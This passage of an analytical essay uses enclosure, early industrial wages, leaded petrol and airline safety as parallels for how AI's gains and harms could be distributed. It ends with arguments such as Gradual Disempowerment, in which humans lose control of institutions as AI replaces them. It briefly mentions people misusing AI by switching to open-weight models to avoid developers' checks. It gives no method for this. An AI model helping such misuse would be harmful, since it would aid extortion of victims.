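The yield estimate is 0.45 in natural logarithms, which strictly means a rise of 57%, but it is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 8% to 128%. It also covers only parishes whose decision to apply depended on their chances in Parliament. For the average parish, Heldring and colleagues estimate an effect 75 to 78% smaller, or roughly 11%. The effect falls towards zero when they leave out more than about 100 of the nearest parishes. This may be because distant parishes had different committees, but an unmeasured local cause could also produce the pattern.

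Robert Allen, an economic historian, found almost no gain from enclosure. In a sample of 231 farms that the writer Arthur Young described between 1768 and 1770, enclosed parishes had lower yields than open ones and were no more productive. Allen's later work put the gain in wheat yields at 1.9%. Heldring and his co-authors answer that nobody knows how Young chose his farms, and that comparisons like Allen's do not account for why some parishes enclosed and others didn't.

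Both sides find that rents rose, so landowners gained either way. They disagree about yields, and therefore about whether enclosure also created wealth. Heldring and his co-authors estimate that rents rose by about 25% on plots with records from before and after enclosure. If rent is 30% of income, this implies that productivity rose by about 7.5%, with wages and prices held constant so that the whole gain goes to the landowner. Allen, who found that rents rose but productivity did not, concluded that enclosure mostly moved income from other people to landowners.

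The losses are harder to count because few people recorded them. The economists' summary for the Cato Institute cites research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21% in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others. The Gini figures leave out labourers who had no land but lost their grazing and fuel. Young had campaigned for enclosure, but in 1801 he wrote that nineteen out of twenty enclosure bills injured the poor. More people left enclosed parishes than left other parishes. They were more likely than other migrants to move to industrial districts, mainly because those districts were close, but no more likely to work in manufacturing.

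The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", though he acknowledged that it followed the law. Most scholars now find little corruption in the process. Landowners didn't need corruption, because the rules already let the people with the most land decide whether to enclose.

Competition explains very little of the enclosure of open fields. A parish could keep its open fields for decades after its neighbours had enclosed theirs. Enclosure was more likely in parishes with only a few landowners, who found it easier to agree. Organised resistance came late. Campaigners founded the Commons Preservation Society in 1865, and an act of 1876 made further enclosure harder, but by then most of the open fields had gone.

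### Wages in early industrial Britain

Mill owners chose the machines of the industrial revolution, and for decades their workers saw little of the benefit. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by 12%. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) quotes these figures from Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen's *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (2005) reported that the rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840.

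The 12% comes from a wage series by Charles Feinstein, and other series produce different figures. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson (1983) found in *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) used new data on pay and prices, allowed for unemployment, and found that the average working-class family's living standard rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's later series, based on building workers' pay, shows faster growth than Feinstein's. Much of that difference comes from their estimates of what workers paid for food, rent and other goods.

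Prices also affect who seems to have gained. A worker's real wage equals

*s* × (*Y*/*L*) × (*P*ₒ/*P*꜀),

where *s* is labour's share of national income, *Y*/*L* is output per worker, *P*ₒ is the price of what the country produces and *P*꜀ is the price of what workers buy. If the two prices had moved together, Allen's figures would mean that labour's share fell by 23%, for instance from 60% of income to 46%. If labour's share had not changed, the goods workers bought must have become 30% dearer compared with the goods they made.

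Allen believes profits grew at the expense of both labour and land. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, argues that labour's share changed little. He finds that wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, but lagged behind it when measured against the prices of what they consumed. Workers' living standards grew slowly on both accounts, but only in Allen's did mill owners take a growing share of income. If Crafts is right, the political question is partly about the price of food. The Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain until 1846, raised the price of bread and helped landowners.

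Real wages caught up between 1840 and 1900, rising by 123% while output per worker rose by 90%. Allen attributes this mainly to capital accumulation. New machinery raised the return on investment, factory owners invested much of their profit, and the growing stock of machines and buildings eventually made workers productive enough to earn more. In his model, the surge in inequality was part of the growth process and helped to fund it.

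Politics cannot have started the recovery in wages, because most of the reforms came later. Parliament banned unions in 1799 and 1800, lifted the ban in 1824, and gave unions secure legal status only in 1871. Many urban working men first got the vote in 1867, and many rural ones in 1884. But political power did affect how the later gains were shared. Until 1875, employers could bring criminal charges against workers who left a job in breach of contract. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) that after Parliament repealed this law, wages rose more in the counties where employers had prosecuted most.

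Factory laws dealt with harms that higher average wages would not have fixed. An 1833 act barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited older children's hours and provided for four inspectors. In 1847 Parliament set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in those mills.

Rivalry between employers mattered here just as the argument about AI developers describes. In 1863, 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law to limit child labour. They said no agreement among manufacturers could prevent the evils they deplored. Parliament extended the factory laws to potteries the next year. But companies may also benefit from the regulation they request. Howard Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) argues that large steam-powered mills benefited from the 1833 Factory Act because it hurt rivals that used water power and needed long hours when the rivers were full.

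### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, the badly timed combustion that limited engine power. Drivers liked the result, and the additive cost about a penny a gallon. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), the GM chemist Thomas Midgley calculated in 1923 that the additive could capture a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it, and DuPont, a part-owner of GM, helped manufacture it.

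The companies had warnings before the first sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health" and that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

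The companies then paid for a US Bureau of Mines study and gradually took control of the study. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* traces this through the terms of three contracts between the companies and the bureau.

| Date | What the contract said about publication |
|---|---|
| September 1923 | The bureau could report its final conclusions fairly freely |
| June 1924 | GM could comment on and criticise every manuscript first |
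| August 1924 | Ethyl could also refuse approval |

In October 1924 five workers died at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, after days of convulsions and hallucinations. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers fell seriously ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the last death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger to the public was "seemingly remote". Critics pointed out that the bureau's researchers had kept their test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust build up.

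At a government conference in May 1925, the companies said they had no practical substitute for lead, but Kovarik shows from their own papers that they knew of several. Petrol containing 10 to 20% alcohol prevented knock as well as leaded petrol did, and about two dozen countries already used such blends. Oil companies sold fuel containing benzene, and new refining methods produced better petrol without additives. Four months after the conference, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately to GM that benzene blends were "equal or superior" to leaded petrol at preventing knock.

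These papers prove that the public claim was false, but not that any substitute would have been as cheap across the whole American market. Benzene is also poisonous. Alcohol was the safest choice, but GM could not patent it. Lead was much more profitable for the company that owned the patents than for anyone else, as GM's researchers expected when they chose it.

In January 1926, a committee of medical experts reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline. But it had studied only a few people for a short time and warned that widespread use might be more dangerous, so it asked for the research to continue. For the next 40 years, nearly all of that research came from a laboratory run by Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director.

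Competition hurried the launch of leaded petrol. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told his technical director that "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ethyl Gasoline Corp. v. United States* (1940) records that nearly all the leading American refiners went on to buy the additive under Ethyl's licences. A refiner that avoided lead could not freely advertise that it did so. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered one such refiner, Cushing, to stop suggesting that leaded petrol was dangerous.

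Ethyl was nearly a monopoly, however, so rivalry cannot be the main explanation. Drivers noticed the extra power from leaded gasoline and did not pay for the damage to other people's health, so a single oil company with no competitors would have had the same reason to sell it.

The harm became clear only after independent scientists began to measure it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the northern hemisphere's air contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points.

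McFarland and his co-authors had no national blood tests from before 1976, so they inferred earlier levels from petrol sales. Their total also includes lead from paint and pipes. But direct measurements support the general picture. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, above today's threshold for concern. The average fell from 16.5 in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, after most of the lead had been removed from petrol.

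The withdrawal of leaded petrol began after the Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in exhaust fumes. GM wanted to make those cuts with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, and it no longer profited from the additive because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. Regulators ordered the first reductions in lead in 1973, Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could act without proof of actual harm. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after it went on sale. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021.

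UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) credits the worldwide ban with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saving $2.45 trillion. East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces the dollar figure to a single 2010 study, so it is a rough estimate at best. The World Bank concluded more cautiously in 1996 that health care savings alone were worth more than ten times the cost of switching.

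### Why airlines had to be safe

Commercial aviation is also a fast-moving technology sold by fierce competitors, yet it became very safe. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculate that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell about 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The manufacturer of an unsafe aircraft can lose its market, because a crash kills the airline's own customers and makes the news the same day, and investigators can usually find the cause. Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had a lead of several years until two broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue and published their findings. An improved Comet did not enter service until 1958, the same year as Boeing's 707, which sold far better.

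Investors respond too. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's share price fell significantly after a crash only if the airline was at fault. Investors can make this distinction only if someone establishes fault. Government investigators did this for aircraft, but people who bought Ford's seat belts in 1956 could hardly tell a strong buckle from a weak one.

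Early airlines wanted regulation because people were afraid to fly. Industry leaders supported the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. After 1978, the United States let its airlines compete freely on fares but kept the safety rules, and flying continued to become safer. Financial pressure still had some effect on safety. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among the smaller ones.

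Boeing's 737 MAX shows how the arrangement can fail. Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus model and wanted to offer an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. It added software that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the affair cost Boeing around $20 billion, but the penalty came too late to influence the design. Airlines and regulators had not understood that design, so competition rewarded Boeing for a risk its customers could not see, as it had rewarded Ethyl.

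Airlines also had customers with hidden purposes, since a hijacker bought a ticket like anybody else. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, hijackers took over American airliners dozens of times a year at the peak. Airlines resisted searching every passenger, partly because they feared that honest travellers would object to the delay and the suspicion. An airline that searched passengers when its rivals did not might have lost customers to them. The government required all airlines to screen every passenger from January 1973, and hijackings in the United States fell from more than two dozen in 1972 to almost none in 1973.

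The new searches inconvenienced millions of honest people, but all airlines imposed them at once, so nobody could avoid them by changing airline. They worked because a metal detector can detect a gun without relying on its owner's word. A developer that receives a request for software flaws has no equally reliable sign to look for. The extortionist could also avoid the developer's checks by using an open-weight model, just as a passenger could avoid the searches by boarding at an airport without a checkpoint.

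### Who decides what technology is for

*Power and Progress* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) argues from a thousand years of history that new technology does not automatically make most people better off. Workers share in the gains only if two conditions hold.

The first is that the technology makes employers want more workers. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day. One new machine lets two attendants make 200 yards. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 100, but the owner no longer needs the other eight. A different machine lets each weaver make 20 yards, and the owner can profit by hiring an eleventh. Both machines double total output, but only the second gives employers a reason to compete for labour and raise wages.

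The second condition is that workers can claim part of the increase, through unions, laws or the chance of a better job elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson add that powerful people choose between the two kinds of machine according to their own interests and vision of progress. Democracy and organised labour can change that choice. Acemoglu and Johnson think this happened in the decades after the Second World War, when wages grew broadly in line with productivity, and that it could happen again with AI.

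British wages don't fit part of this account well, because they began to rise before most workers could vote or join a secure union, and Allen's model attributes much of the rise to investment. The evidence on criminal prosecution supports the second condition better, because wages rose when employers lost a specific legal power.

It is also hard to predict which machines will create work. A government trying to steer technology in 1800 might easily have blocked the steam engine. If people infer who had power from who gained, the theory can also explain any result. Acemoglu and Johnson can avoid this only by identifying power independently, for example by who had a vote in the parish.

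Another objection is that most people gain from technology through lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competition passed most of the rest to customers. Enclosure, early factories and leaded petrol are famous partly because they went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often new technology goes badly. However, Nordhaus's estimate does not subtract harm to outsiders. A similar calculation for leaded petrol would count the cheap fuel as a benefit to drivers but leave out the harm to children who breathed the fumes.

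### When states and companies no longer need people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) fear that AI could remove powerful people's reason to share anything. They draw on the example of countries that live on oil or minerals. A government that depends on taxes from a skilled population has reason to build schools and roads and to listen to complaints, while one that can live on oil revenue needs only the wells and the people who guard them.

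1. AI becomes able to do most jobs more cheaply than people. Companies replace junior staff first and then work upwards.
2. Companies that refuse to do this lose to those that do.
3. Governments and companies come to earn their income from AI systems and the computers they run on.
4. They therefore have less reason to invest in people or to keep them content.
5. Ordinary people can no longer bargain by withholding their work, so they lose influence over the laws that might have protected them.

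Drago and Laine propose preventing AI disasters by technical means that do not require central control, spreading capable AI widely so that people remain economically useful, and strengthening democratic institutions. They would have reason to dislike access programmes that give large organisations the strongest models first.

The weakest part of the analogy may be the claim that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally have this effect. Many badly governed oil states were badly governed before they found oil. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it put the revenue into a public fund. Today's democracies could likewise tax AI companies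 while voters still have the power to demand it.

Drago and Laine would have to reply that Norway still needed its people. Oil never replaced its teachers, soldiers and civil servants, but their argument assumes that AI could. If it does, the oil states understate the harm to the population. The fourth and fifth steps of the argument are much weaker if AI leaves many jobs that only people can do.

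*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that a powerful group wants to exclude everyone else. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, create, vote, fight and pay taxes. As AI takes over those roles, this need no longer helps keep the systems roughly in line with human interests. Each institution has good reasons of its own to adopt AI, since those that don't will fall behind. The effects also strengthen one another. For example, companies with fewer human workers can lobby for rules that suit them, and AI-made media can make those rules seem normal. Humans may eventually be unable to regain control, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans the outcome.

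One objection is that people would notice they were losing influence. AI systems that faithfully served their users could warn them and help them organise, and people would still own the companies and hold the votes. Kulveit and his co-authors can answer that giving each person good advice separately doesn't solve a problem of competition. The 26 pottery firms understood what was wrong and still needed Parliament to act. But Parliament did act, and a population that saw the danger early might do the same. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would understand what was happening before they lost their political power. No past case can settle that, because no earlier technology could replace people in nearly every role.

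### How well the parallels fit

Enclosure best fits the claim that elites gained at the population's expense. In Britain's factories, owners gained first. Most workers' living standards eventually rose far above their old level, but too late for many who had worked in the early mills. Leaded petrol enriched a few companies, but it also benefited ordinary drivers, and executives' children breathed the polluted air too.

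The cases also differ in how closely they resemble the choice between restricting an AI system and accepting misuse.

| Case | What produced the harmful choice | Did the harm depend on a user's hidden purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Landowners' political power | No |
| Child labour in potteries | Competition that made restraint costly | No |
| Leaded petrol | Profit from a product that harmed outsiders | No |
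| Boeing 737 MAX | Competition, with a defect that buyers could not see | No |
| Hijacking before 1973 | Airlines' reluctance to inconvenience passengers | Yes |

Every gallon of leaded petrol did some damage, so regulators could ban it without judging drivers' intentions. Drivers lost little by switching to unleaded fuel. By contrast, a ban on AI systems answering questions about software flaws would also deny help to the engineers who repair them. Leaded petrol is a good parallel for the harm to outsiders and for a company's control over the evidence, but it makes restricting a dual-use system look easier than it is. Enclosure is more relevant to the fear that AI will concentrate power.

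Hijacking is the closest parallel to the problem of the hospital engineer and the extortionist. One difference is that an airline could count its hijackings and everyone knew which airline had carried the hijacker, but an extortionist's victims may never learn which AI system helped him.
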